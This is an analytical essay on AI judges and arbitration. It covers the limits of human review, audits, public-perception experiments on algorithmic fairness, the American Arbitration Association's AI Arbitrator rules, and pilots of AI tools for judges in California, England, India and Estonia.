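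Reviewers can also make correct decisions wrong. If an AI gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a reviewer corrects 20 but wrongly changes 2 percent of the other 950, the total falls only from 50 errors to 49. If a better AI gets only 10 wrong and the same reviewer corrects 4, errors rise from 10 to about 26. Human sign-off therefore improves accuracy less as the AI gets better, unless the reviewer gets better too.

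Warnings may help reviewers. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 people without legal expertise decide whether to grant parole. Their decisions showed less bias by sex and ethnicity when they saw AI recommendations with a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias than when they decided alone. But the researchers had generated the charts randomly and deliberately balanced the recommendations, so the participants cannot have learned anything true about a real system's bias. The charts may have reminded them to be careful, which is useful but doesn't mean they could spot a faulty decision.

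Even a reviewer who catches few errors gives the losing party someone to complain about. This helps only if the reviewer had the time, information and power to decide otherwise. If not, the reviewer's signature mainly protects whoever designed the system from blame.

### Checking the system instead of the decision

The EU's AI Act requires institutions that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Courts may be inclined to give this role to the judges who use the system. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop*, examines the skills, motives and biases judges would bring to oversight and finds the task too big for them alone. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) proposes dedicated oversight bodies, partly because judges may lack full control over the systems they use. The Act requires providers to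 make overseers aware of automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call the resulting split of responsibility between providers and the institutions using their systems asymmetric.

The lodgers' case shows why Banks may be right. A judge who reviews 300 AI decisions a year might see two deposit claims by lodgers, both rejected for reasons that look sensible. Even a careful judge couldn't tell from those two claims that lodgers never win, because noticing the pattern requires comparing all such claims.

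Defenders of AI judges can turn this into an argument for a license. An auditor can run a single AI system through 10,000 cases to find out how it treats lodgers, but nobody can run 1,000 human judges through the same cases. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, develops this idea for American government agencies, which reported 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory, 445 of them high-impact. He argues that expertise has always made government harder to oversee, and that courts have responded by checking procedures because they could not check the substance. AI could make government both capable and understandable to outsiders.

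Caputo proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. If an update effectively changes the rule the system applies, the agency would have to follow the procedure for changing a rule. Courts would defer to agencies because they had audited their systems against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, rather than because of their expertise. Because one audit can cover many decisions, the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

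Accountability through audits is better than what human judges offer now for faults that run through many cases, but worse for a person with an unusual case. An audit may establish that an AI decides 97 percent of deposit claims correctly, but a claimant among the other 3 percent needs someone to look at her claim. If the appeal court defers to the audit, she will lose because of a test that did not include her case. Caputo makes the proposal for agencies, and a court system that adopted it would need to keep individual appeals, decided by someone who does not defer to the audit or rely on the same model.

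An audit also needs someone who must act on it. If the auditors report that lodgers always lose and the court keeps using the system because it shortens the backlog, the lodgers are no better off. A license could name an official who has to suspend the system after such a finding, reopen the affected cases, and answer to the legislature for any delay. An official who ignored the report could be at fault in the ordinary sense.

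## How fair people think AI decisions are

People could think an AI judge treats them unfairly even if the court audited it and let every loser appeal to a human. Researchers have measured this reaction by having people read about a decision and rate it. Their experiments build on studies of procedural justice that began in the 1970s with human judges.

### Why people want a hearing

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) summarises earlier research on why people want a hearing, then extends it to AI. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker argued that people want one because it gives them some control over the result. A tenant who tells the judge about her broken boiler, for example, may change the decision. Control can't be the only reason, because in 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley found that people rated a decision as fairer if they had a chance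 to speak, even when that chance came too late to affect the outcome. One explanation is that letting people speak acknowledges them as members of the community. They must also feel that somebody listened, so an obvious sham does not help.

Tom Tyler argued that people obey the law partly because they think it is fair, and that litigants more readily accept a decision against them if they think the procedure was fair. A court that seems unfair may therefore have more trouble enforcing its orders.

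The 1990 finding is a problem for both sides of the debate about AI judges. It is evidence that people want more from an authority than good results. But it also means that people can feel fairly treated after a hearing that changed nothing, and Fuller would not have counted such a hearing as taking part in the decision.

### John Smith loses three cases

In September 2020, Chen and colleagues had 1,710 Americans, chosen to resemble the national population, read about a man called John Smith. Each participant read one of three cases, and John lost in all of them:

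- An arbitration refuses him a refund for a $2,500 camera that he says arrived with a smudge on the lens.
- A court denies him bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car.
- A court gives him the maximum sentence for manslaughter, 15 years, because a bank teller died of a heart attack when he waved a gun during a robbery.

The researchers varied three other things. The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. John had a hearing in some versions but not in others. In a hearing before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm also assessed his credibility and emotions. The reasoning either followed a flowchart that anyone could check or was too complex to describe simply. This 3×2×2×2 design produced 24 versions.

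On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the procedure 0.466 points less fair when the algorithm made the decision. Ratings rose by 0.297 points when there was a hearing and by 0.305 points when the reasoning was understandable.

Participants in this study rated human procedures as modestly fairer than algorithmic ones, with averages of about 4.4 and 4.0, both near the middle of the scale. The type of case mattered more. Participants gave about 4.4 to an algorithm that sent John to prison for 15 years, but only about 3.6 to a human arbitrator who refused to refund his camera. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration, but the cases differ in too many ways to be sure.

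The study gives no good evidence that the stakes affect how much people mind an algorithm, but it is too small to rule out an effect. The estimated gap was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the prison sentence, and differences of this size could easily be chance.

The first study also gave weak evidence that people value a hearing less when a machine conducts it. A hearing added 0.47 points before a human and only 0.13 before the algorithm, a difference just short of statistical significance. To check this, the researchers ran the bail case again in March 2021 with 5,086 people. A hearing added 0.36 points before a human and 0.23 before the algorithm, again not a significant difference. People may value a hearing somewhat less before a machine, but they still see some value in it.

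In the second study, humans were rated 0.578 points fairer than algorithms. A hearing and understandable reasoning together raised ratings by 0.582 points, so an algorithm that offered both was rated no less fair than a human who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It could matter where officials now decide cases on paper in a few minutes, if an AI could give everyone a hearing at low cost. But a human who also held a hearing and explained the decision would again be rated fairer than the algorithm.

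### Do people simply doubt that AI gets it right?

Chen and colleagues also used a statistical analysis to estimate how much of the gap each of four beliefs explained. Participants had estimated how often the decision-maker was right and judged whether it had considered all the facts, understood John's perspective and given him a chance to speak.

| Belief about the decision-maker | Share of the gap it explained |
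|---|---|
| How often it is right | 29.3% |
| Whether it considered all the relevant facts | 27.3% |
| Whether it understood John's perspective | 12.0% |
| Whether John had a good opportunity to speak | 2.0% |

If people rate AI decisions as less fair mainly because they doubt that AI is accurate and thorough, evidence that it is should change their minds, which is encouraging for supporters of the output argument. Chen and colleagues think people could even come to see AI decisions as fairer than human ones.

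Proof that an AI judge is accurate would probably narrow the gap but not close it. In the analysis, beliefs about accuracy left about 0.42 of the 0.59 points unexplained. These estimates depend on an assumption the researchers could not verify, because they assigned the decision-maker at random but could not do the same with beliefs.

A more direct approach is to show people a track record. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, did this at the University of Toronto with 179 online participants. Each participant saw ten loan applicants, a prediction of whether each would repay, and then whether they had. Half read that a credit analyst had made the predictions, and the others read that a statistical model had. Four of the ten predictions were wrong. In one version the mistakes affected two men and two women, while in the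 other they affected all four women who had repaid.

The participants rated the model as less accurate, less fair and harder to understand than the analyst, although both had made the same predictions and mistakes. The difference appeared after a single mistake, and it grew when all the mistakes affected women. Participants gave similar ratings to an analyst biased against women and an unbiased model.

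This was a small study of loan predictions, and a predictor that gets four cases in ten wrong would impress few people. A record much better than a human's might persuade more of them. But people who had just seen a model and a human get identical results thought the model's were worse, so publishing an AI judge's accuracy may improve its reputation less than Chen and colleagues hope.

Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, gave 264 participants different information about whether a human, an AI or both together had made a legal decision. Participants rated the decision less fair when they believed an AI had made it, both in its procedure and in how it treated the people involved. When they believed a human and an AI had decided together, their ratings were close to those for a human alone.

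### When the label should count

When people know the source of an output, they respond differently to an AI's than to a human's, even if the two are identical. Volokh's blind test cannot detect this because it hides the source from the evaluators, whereas litigants normally know who the judge is. An AI could therefore win every blind comparison and still leave losing parties less satisfied than a human judge would.

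Defenders of the output argument can call this prejudice. Many examiners mark scripts without names because a candidate's name should not affect the mark, and perhaps the word "AI" on a judgment should not affect its rating either. Woods' charge of robophobia fits the Toronto results well. The participants saw the model's full record, so they were mistaken to rate it as less accurate than the analyst, whose record was identical.

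Ratings of procedure are different, because the text of a judgment does not show the whole procedure. Readers who learned that a judge had tossed a coin before writing a flawless judgment would rightly rate the procedure as less fair. The experiments show that people treat the label "an AI decided this" as relevant too, but they cannot show whether it is a similarly good reason to rate a procedure as less fair. That depends on the arguments about authority, reasons and equality.

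### A human signature closes the gap

The easiest way to make AI decisions seem fair may be to have a human approve them. In two experiments with 7,651 participants, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) compared sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, and by a human who received the algorithm's recommendation but had the final say. Human approval eliminated the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the human barely reviewed the recommendation.

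The effect was complete among white and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. An earlier Tinbergen Institute seminar abstract, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), reported from more than 4,800 observations that both Black and white participants considered robot courts less fair than human ones, but that the gap was smaller among Black participants. Perhaps people who expect less fairness from human judges see a smaller loss of fairness when a machine replaces one and a smaller gain when a human signs the machine's work, but the experiments did not test this.

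The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal human oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. Suppose two courts use the same AI, but judges in the first spend an hour on each draft and often change it, while judges in the second spend a minute and almost never do. If the experimental results apply to real courts, the public will think both are as fair as an ordinary court. The second court will then have little reason to have its judges spend longer on each draft, although a quick sign-off may catch few errors.

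Participants may have been indifferent to the length of the review because they cared mainly that a person had the final say and would answer for the result. The judge in the second court does have the power to stop and look again, but high fairness ratings cannot show whether she has the time to do so.

### What reasons are worth

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested how giving reasons for a decision affects how fair people think it is. Their 4,250 German participants read official replies to an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a student applying for a master's programme. Each reply either carried a human signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

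Some replies gave no reason, and others gave one of four kinds of reason. The table shows how much each kind raised fairness ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with no reason.

| Reason given, with the daycare reply as the example | Human decided | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| The authority applied the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general criteria, such as the capacity of the chosen centres | +0.34 | +0.48 |
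| The criteria, and that centres further away could have led to an offer | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| The criteria, and that the chosen centres had no free place | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Giving reasons about the individual case raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human ones. It narrowed the gap between them from about half a point to about 0.2, and in the asylum and university cases no significant difference remained. An automated decision that gave the cause of the result scored about 0.6 points higher than a human decision with no reason. Officials who send out unexplained refusals could make them seem fairer by giving reasons, whether or not they use AI.

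The first row of the table is less reassuring. The mother learns nothing from "We applied the applicable regulations", since an authority is supposed to do that anyway, yet the statement raised the ratings. Participants also couldn't check whether the more specific reasons were true, so a plausible invented reason would presumably have raised the ratings just as much. The cases were also simple, since a daycare centre either has a free place or it doesn't. Many judgments require discretion, and Henning and Langenbach leave open how well reasons would work in those cases.

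### Does an appeal matter only because of errors?

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested whether people want appeals and human reviewers only as protection against mistakes, in which case better AI would eventually make these safeguards unnecessary. Their study, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, varied the error rate and the procedure separately.

In one study, 1,919 American job seekers saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose which system in each pair they would rather be evaluated by. The systems wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30 percent of qualified applicants. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that a participant would choose a system.

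| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of the AI alone | 28.7 |
| 10% wrongful rejections instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| A human decides among those who pass an AI screening, instead of the AI alone | 25.7 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| The option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
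| An independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Adding a human to the decision process influenced choices about as much as a very large improvement in output: 200 fewer wrongful rejections for every 1,000 qualified applicants.

The value people placed on human review hardly changed whether the AI wrongly rejected 100 or 300 in every 1,000 qualified applicants. If they valued review only because it corrects mistakes, they should have wanted it much more at the higher error rate. The value of a bias audit and of the option of a human evaluation from the start also hardly changed. The advantage of having a human decide was, if anything, slightly smaller at the higher rate.

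Wang and colleagues could not rule out other explanations. Applicants may doubt that an employer who makes so many mistakes would run a good appeal, or they may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate. Even so, the results weaken the claim that people will stop caring about procedure once AI is accurate enough.

The bias audit came last, probably because it gives a rejected applicant nothing to use. This is a problem for proposals like Caputo's that rely on audits, because audits seem to do little to make a rejected person feel fairly treated, even if they expose many faults.

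Procedure could matter more in court than in hiring, because a job applicant can usually apply elsewhere but a defendant cannot choose another judge.

### Other disputes and other countries

People object to AI judges more in some kinds of dispute than in others. In *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI*, Fujita and Watamura (2026) asked Japanese participants, 1,384 in the first study and 596 in the second, to rate how acceptable an AI judge would be in 46 legal disputes. The disputes fell into two groups based on their answers. Participants strongly preferred a human judge in disputes about personal relationships. They were more open to AI in disputes about institutions and procedures, but still preferred a human in most cases.

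By contrast, Chen and colleagues found in 2022 that the gap did not vary significantly between cases. But in their camera, bail and sentencing cases, John Smith always faced a company or the state, never a relative or neighbour, so the American study could have missed the distinction that mattered in Japan. In the second Japanese study, participants' general expectations of AI predicted their answers better than anything else, which suggests that experience with AI could change those answers.

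The Volokh Conspiracy's *Kenya Survey* describes an experiment by Brian Flanagan and colleagues with a representative sample of 2,246 people in Kenya. In one of its four cases, a man rides a bodaboda, a motorcycle or bicycle taxi, into a shopping mall to stop a violent attack, although a rule forbids riding one there. A court convicts or acquits him, guided by research from either a legal researcher or a computer program. Participants considered the rulings equally legitimate whichever source the court used, apart from a small bias against the program in one case.

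In the Kenyan experiment, the program did the research and a human court made the decision. The sign-off experiments were similar, and the gap among Americans also disappeared there. The Kenyan result therefore doesn't show that Kenyans accept AI judges more readily than Americans do. To compare the two countries, researchers would have to run the same experiment with an AI that makes the decision.

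### What a rating can prove

These experiments measure perceived legitimacy, or something close to it, not normative legitimacy. The people in the impostor's courtroom would have rated her very highly, even though she had forged her appointment.

Fairness ratings can still matter to normative legitimacy indirectly. On Raz's theory, an AI judge whose rulings people distrust and ignore would settle few disputes and so have little authority, however accurate it was. A legislature also has some reason to respect what citizens want from their courts, even when it finds no good argument for those wishes. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh agrees but expects the initial shock to fade, as it did with life insurance and in vitro fertilisation.

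If he is right, today's ratings are a poor guide to whether people would accept AI judges after using them for ten years. But Demir and colleagues still found the gap in 2026, after capable chatbots had arrived.

No one in these experiments had to obey a decision either. The link between fairness and obedience comes from research on human authorities, and it is unclear whether a difference of half a point on a questionnaire would lead more people to ignore a court order. People also put up with institutions they doubt. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 7.8 percent of the job seekers considered AI hiring illegitimate but still intended to apply to employers who used it. Similarly, if most losing parties paid what an AI judge ordered, the court could not infer that they accepted the judge, because they might only fear the bailiffs.

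Unlike people who spend a few minutes reading about John Smith, real litigants have something to lose, may have waited a year for a hearing, and know things about the case that the judge does not. This could make them more hostile to an AI judge or more grateful for a quick answer. John Smith also always lost, and research that Wang and colleagues cite found that people care most about procedure when the result goes against them, so the gap may be smaller among winners.

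A small-claims court could find out more by randomly assigning willing parties to a human or an AI judge, with the same right of appeal, and comparing how fair both sides thought the procedure was, how many appealed, and how many losers paid without enforcement. If 70 percent of losers paid after a human decision and 65 percent after an AI decision, the court would need about 1,400 cases of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The trial would probably still understate the gap in the whole population, because the people most opposed to AI judges would refuse to take part.

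### Could a court hide the AI?

The experiments suggest that an easy way to get people to accept an AI judge is to not tell them about it. Suppose a small-claims court lets an AI decide its cases and prints a retired judge's name under each judgment. If the decisions are as accurate as before, and losing parties consider them fair, pay promptly and rarely appeal, has the court done anything wrong?

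Supporters of the output argument might say that a court that hides its use of AI is only protecting good decisions from prejudice. If litigants rated identical judgments as less fair when a woman had signed them, that wouldn't show that women have less right to judge, and some people would see no harm in a woman signing with her initials. Supporters could argue that a court likewise has no reason to indulge hostility to AI if that hostility is equally groundless.

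The difference is that the woman really is the judge, and her initials hide only her sex, which gives nobody a legitimate complaint. People do disagree about whether an AI may decide a case, and a court that hides the AI gets its way by keeping opponents from learning that there is anything to object to. In Quebec, the care provider was able to challenge the arbitrator's award only because invented citations revealed the use of AI. If the citations had been flawless and the award had carried a false name, the provider would have had the same objection but no chance to raise it. Rights to have a human intervene, or to learn what part an AI played, are also useless to someone who believes that a human decided.

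Hiding the AI's role would not produce the acceptance that the court wants, either. The litigants accept the decision believing that a retired judge made it, so they have formed no view about the AI. This secrecy matters especially if authority depends on public authorisation, as Lazar argues, because voters cannot authorise or withdraw a power that they do not know exists. If the secret came out, people would have reason to doubt every judgment with a human name on it, including those that humans had written.

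Failing to disclose AI's part in a decision is harder to condemn than printing a false name on it. Judges do not usually announce that a law clerk wrote the first draft, and few litigants would care that software had corrected the spelling. A sensible rule would require disclosure when the AI's part could give a litigant grounds to complain, for example because it proposed the result or assessed a witness. The chance that the losing party might object is a good reason to disclose such use, even if it makes the judge reluctant to do so.

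Human-washing is the more likely danger because a court can do it without lying, by truthfully stating that a judge reviewed and approved every decision. Publishing how long the reviews take would not be enough, since participants in the sign-off experiments accepted even minimal review. People would learn more if the court published how many drafts each judge handles, how often judges change the result, and how many errors they catch when testers plant some deliberately. Far fewer people would find "reviewed by a judge" reassuring if they knew the judge had approved 5,000 drafts in a row and missed nine of ten planted errors.

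The same test applies to hearings and explanations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a court could use their results to deceive the public, by holding long hearings that never affect the outcome or giving soothing explanations that are untrue. A hearing before an AI is a real improvement if what the tenant says can change the decision. Otherwise, the hearing makes the decision seem fair to her only as long as she doesn't know that what she says has no effect.

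However, people can agree not to know whether a human or an AI is deciding their case. Two companies could accept that either a human or an AI, chosen at random, will arbitrate their dispute, and that they will learn which only after rating the decision. Neither would be deceived, and either could refuse. A series of such cases would also show whether parties with real money at stake find an AI's decisions as fair as a human's when they don't know the source.

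## AI in arbitration and the courts

American companies can already agree to let an AI propose the result of their dispute. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit body, began offering what it calls an AI Arbitrator. The service started with two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide without hearing witnesses (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Courts in California, England and India are trying out AI assistants for judges. We can compare these systems by asking what the AI decides, what evidence the institution relied on to approve it, who may refuse it, and who signs the result.

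### From filing to award

Suppose a plasterer claims $40,000 from a building contractor, who refuses to pay because the plasterer finished late. The plasterer can file the claim online under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) for a fee of $2,500.

The contractor has ten business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, the AAA refunds the fee, and the case goes to an ordinary arbitrator if the contract provides for AAA arbitration. If it agrees, both sides have consented to let the AI "make a preliminary decision in the case". A human arbitrator then reviews that decision, revises it if necessary and issues it as the award.

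The American Arbitration Association has made the consent requirement clearer since the launch. Under its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the timetable began once the contractor had responded or the deadline for responding had passed. Under the 2026 version, it begins only after the contractor has agreed, so a contractor who ignores the notice does not end up in an AI-led case.

The parties can also consent before they have a dispute, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel explains in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). A plasterer who needs the job may sign whatever arbitration clause the contractor has put in the building contract. That consent is less of a choice than it would be if the plasterer knew what was at stake.

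Once both sides have agreed, the plasterer has ten business days to send in arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The contractor then has ten to answer, and the plasterer another ten to reply. The AI summarises these submissions, and both sides can comment on the summaries. If the AI leaves out an email in which the contractor extended the deadline, the plasterer can point out the omission.

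The AI also selects the human arbitrator from the AAA's roster, so it picks the person who will check its work. If a party objects to the arbitrator, for example because of bias, the AAA removes that person and the AI selects another.

The American Arbitration Association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, describes the remaining steps. The AI lists the key issues, which the arbitrator can edit, and then analyses each one. The arbitrator can comment on the analysis before the AI drafts an award, and may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. The award is due within five business days of the parties' deadline for commenting on the summaries.

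The parties don't see the analysis or the draft. If the AI treats the contractor's email as a friendly remark that did not change the contract, and the arbitrator lets this stand, the plasterer finds out only from the award. At that point, the plasterer can ask the arbitrator to correct a typing mistake or a sum, but the arbitrator may not reconsider the decision.

Ordinary arbitrators do not show the parties their drafts either, but they are responsible for both the draft and the award. In an AI-led case, a party could learn from the AI's draft how much the human arbitrator had changed.

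### Training, speed and accuracy

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) trained its AI arbitrator on more than 1,500 construction awards and on expert-labelled examples. Construction lawyers and arbitrators gave feedback during testing. The AAA's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025) quotes its technology chief, Diana Didia, as saying the aim was a system that can "emulate human judgment". Mayer Brown (2025) quotes another AAA representative, who called it "designed to replicate a human judgment".

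This suggests that the system is meant to match what experienced arbitrators would decide, whether or not they would be right. If arbitrators have tended to undervalue claims for delay, a system that imitates them perfectly will undervalue those claims too.

It would still be useful to know how well the system imitates arbitrators. The AAA could leave 200 old cases out of the training data, give the AI the parties' submissions, and count how often it reaches the arbitrator's result. The AAA may have done something like this, since it promised to benchmark the drafts against expert judgment. But its product page gives no figures for agreement, accuracy, or how often arbitrators change the drafts.

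The page advertises cases that finish 20 to 25 percent faster and cost 35 to 45 percent less, and attributes similar figures to "early results". But three weeks before the launch, the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave nearly the same figures and attributed them to early testing. According to Quinn Emanuel, the system had not produced any awards as of March 2026. The figures therefore began as estimates from tests, and it is unclear whether real cases have confirmed them.

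According to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), the AAA expects a typical small case to take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. This more optimistic estimate would mean a cut of 40 to 50 percent, about twice what the AAA advertises, but it assumes that the parties work quickly. If they use all the time the rules allow, a case takes 45 business days, or nine weeks, with ten days for the contractor to agree, thirty for the three submissions and five for the award. That total leaves out the time for comments on the summaries. A faster arbitrator cannot shorten the thirty days the parties have to write their submissions.

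Quinn Emanuel says there were no awards by March partly because both sides must agree to use the procedure. A party that owes money often gains from delay, so a quick procedure mainly attracts the party that is owed. The consent requirement protects people who distrust the AI, but it also slows the collection of evidence that might persuade them.

In March, the AAA announced a Resolution Simulator that it hopes will reduce this distrust (American Arbitration Association, 2026). One party submits its side of a dispute and gets a non-binding simulated decision. The simulator uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator, which makes it a good preview but also allows the kind of manipulation that Volokh feared. Unless the AAA limits repeated use, a contractor could try twenty versions of its argument on the simulator and submit the most successful one to the real arbitration. The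 plasterer could do the same, and the human arbitrator might detect the manipulation by either side, but the party with more time and money would have an advantage.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has extended its AI Arbitrator to commercial disputes, again only those with two parties and no witnesses. It said at the launch that starting narrowly would let it test the system's accuracy and oversight, and it says it evaluates reliability and possible bias to support expansion. Until it publishes the results, customers have to take its word for this. The AAA also planned to accept higher-value claims in 2026, and the rules set no upper limit on the amount in dispute.

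### What worries lawyers

A winning party may need a court to enforce the award, sometimes in another country. Most countries have agreed to enforce foreign awards under a treaty called the New York Convention. Akin Gump warns that a losing party could argue that an AI-drafted award was not "made by arbitrators", as the Convention requires, or that enforcing it would violate the enforcing country's public policy. A human signature reduces this risk but may not remove it. Gowling WLG, another law firm, notes that France requires a human arbitrator. The risk is small for the plasterer and contractor if both are American, but a company with assets in several countries should check whether an award would be enforceable there before it agrees to AI arbitration.

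The Quebec ruling that annulled an award for delegation to AI was apparently the first in which a state court set aside an AI-drafted award, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* stresses that the court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI. It asked whether the arbitrator had respected the procedure the parties had chosen. Under that test, parties who choose the AAA's process cannot complain merely because they got an AI draft, since that is part of the process they chose.

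But the parties have also chosen a human to review the draft. An arbitrator who signed it unread would break that agreement, much as the Quebec arbitrator did. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) quotes the court's finding that he had "delegated part of his decision-making power", so an award can be annulled even if the arbitrator delegated only part of the decision.

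This would be much harder to prove against an AAA arbitrator. In Quebec the evidence was in the award, where Gowling WLG counts three non-existent court cases, a fake article and a non-existent arbitral award. In the AAA's process the parties supply the legal authorities, which should make invented ones rarer. The parties do not see the draft, and although they may request copies of case documents, they cannot get those the AAA considers confidential. They also agree never to call the arbitrator as a witness. If the plasterer suspected that the arbitrator had signed without reading, the plasterer would have almost no way to find out.

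The AAA says that if the AI gets a case wrong, the arbitrator is "ultimately responsible" for finding and correcting the error. This responsibility has few consequences, since under the rules neither the AAA nor the arbitrator is liable for anything they do or fail to do. Ordinary arbitrators usually have similar protection, as Akin Gump notes, but when one of them decides badly, the parties at least know whose reasoning failed.

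Gowling WLG also asks how much discretion the human has over the draft. The rules give the arbitrator complete discretion to rewrite any part, but in practice this depends on time and money. The $2,500 fee covers both the AAA's costs and the arbitrator's pay. Even if an arbitrator who charged $400 an hour received the whole fee, it would pay for only about six hours. That may be enough to read a small file and check a draft carefully, but probably not to reject the draft and write a new award, so an arbitrator who disagreed with the AI might have to do some of the work unpaid.

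In *AI Arbitration*, Gorer (2026) suggests that arbitrators could become reviewers of the AI's work, and warns that they may gradually lose their independence if they rely on its drafts more and more. The AAA's process may help, because the arbitrator edits the list of issues before the AI analyses them, so the AI answers questions that a human has approved. But an arbitrator who has approved the questions may also be more willing to accept the answers.

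Bias in the training data is harder for outsiders to assess. Best Lawyers asks which cases the AAA used and who won them, and Gorer points out that awards are often confidential, so nobody else can check. Even a complete list of winners would not show whether the AI is biased. If contractors won 65 percent of the old payment disputes, the reason may be that they kept better records. An AI that learned to value good records would then be right to favour them, but one that learned to favour contractors as such would be biased. In disputes that allow it, the AAA could tell these apart with Volokh's bias test, by changing only which side is the contractor.

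Gorer's last worry is that large disputes will keep going to humans while small ones go to the AI. This would be unfair if the AI were worse, since a $40,000 loss can ruin a plasterer and hardly matter to a large developer. But without the AI, the plasterer may drop the claim because arbitration costs too much, a risk that Akin Gump thinks the AI Arbitrator could reduce. The AI gives small claimants an extra option as long as they can still insist on a human arbitrator at a price they can afford. If they can't, they will have little choice, even though the rules still require their consent.

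### Assistants for judges

Mihalovich and Johnson (2026) report in *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* that two of the state's most important courts are testing a tool that can draft court orders and research memos. Los Angeles County began its pilot in February 2026. Judges have used the tool mainly in civil cases so far, but documents the reporters obtained suggest it may be extended to criminal cases. Litigants will not know whether a judge is using it on their case.

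A litigant who does not know about the AI tool cannot refuse it or ask what it contributed. An order dismissing a lawsuit looks the same whether the tool wrote up the judge's own decision or proposed the result. Either way, the judge can truthfully say they made the decision.

The Quebec court's concern with delegation could therefore matter here too. According to BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026), the guidelines in that ruling apply by extension to judicial decisions. The ruling does not bind California's courts, but litigants there have a stronger complaint in one respect than the parties to an arbitration, because they did not choose their judge or the procedure and so nobody can argue that they agreed to the tool.

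In England, the government plans to give AI a smaller part in much more serious cases. Scottish Legal News reported in June 2026 that the Ministry of Justice would test AI assistants in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes. The assistants will summarise documents, research precedents, manage files and identify cases that are ready for trial. The ministry hopes to save thousands of hours and reduce the backlog. It promises "highly controlled" tests before any wider use, and says that AI will play no part in judicial decisions. Andrew Thomas of the Criminal Bar Association, which represents criminal barristers, wants clear guidance and checks, and says nobody is suggesting that a computer can dispense justice.

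The ministry's promise is accurate if "decision" means a verdict or a sentence. A jury normally decides guilt in the Crown Court, and it will hear the evidence itself rather than read an AI's summary. But a judge who relies on a summary that omits a witness's first statement may wrongly exclude evidence or misjudge a sentence. A defendant may also spend more months in prison waiting for trial if the AI wrongly marks the case as unready and nobody notices.

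India is testing two tools, according to IANS's *AI Legal Research Assistant Piloted to Aid Judges in India* (2026). The Legal Research Analysis Assistant helps judges with legal research. Digital Courts 2.1 manages case information, transcribes judges' dictation and offers translation. A law minister, Arjun Ram Meghwal, told parliament in July 2026 that both were still being piloted, and that the policies of the Supreme Court and the high courts govern judges' use of such tools. The government has set aside about 536 million rupees for AI and other new technology in the current phase of its court-modernisation project.

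The dictation tool leaves the most to the judge. It can make a serious mistake, such as turning "the court is not satisfied" into "the court is now satisfied", but the judge who dictated the sentence is well placed to notice. Errors in research are harder to catch. If the assistant finds nine relevant precedents but misses the tenth, the binding one, nothing in the list will show that a case is missing. The judge has to search independently to discover this, which takes some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

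### Looking for a robot judge

Estonia is the usual example of a country that has gone further. In March 2019 the magazine *Wired* reported that its Ministry of Justice had asked the government's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design a "robot judge" for claims under €7,000. The parties would upload their documents, and the AI would issue a decision that they could appeal to a human. Newspapers and legal scholars repeated the story for years, often as if the system were already in use.

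The ministry denied that Estonia was developing an AI judge in a February 2022 statement, *Estonia does not develop AI Judge*. It called the article misleading and said that the Estonian public sector had never had such a project or planned one. The ministry said it was only looking for ways to automate steps in court procedure. Someone in the government may have discussed a more ambitious idea in 2019 that the ministry later chose not to acknowledge, but the people who cite Estonia do not point to any case decided by an AI judge. Estonia therefore provides no evidence of how well an AI judge works or whether litigants accept one.

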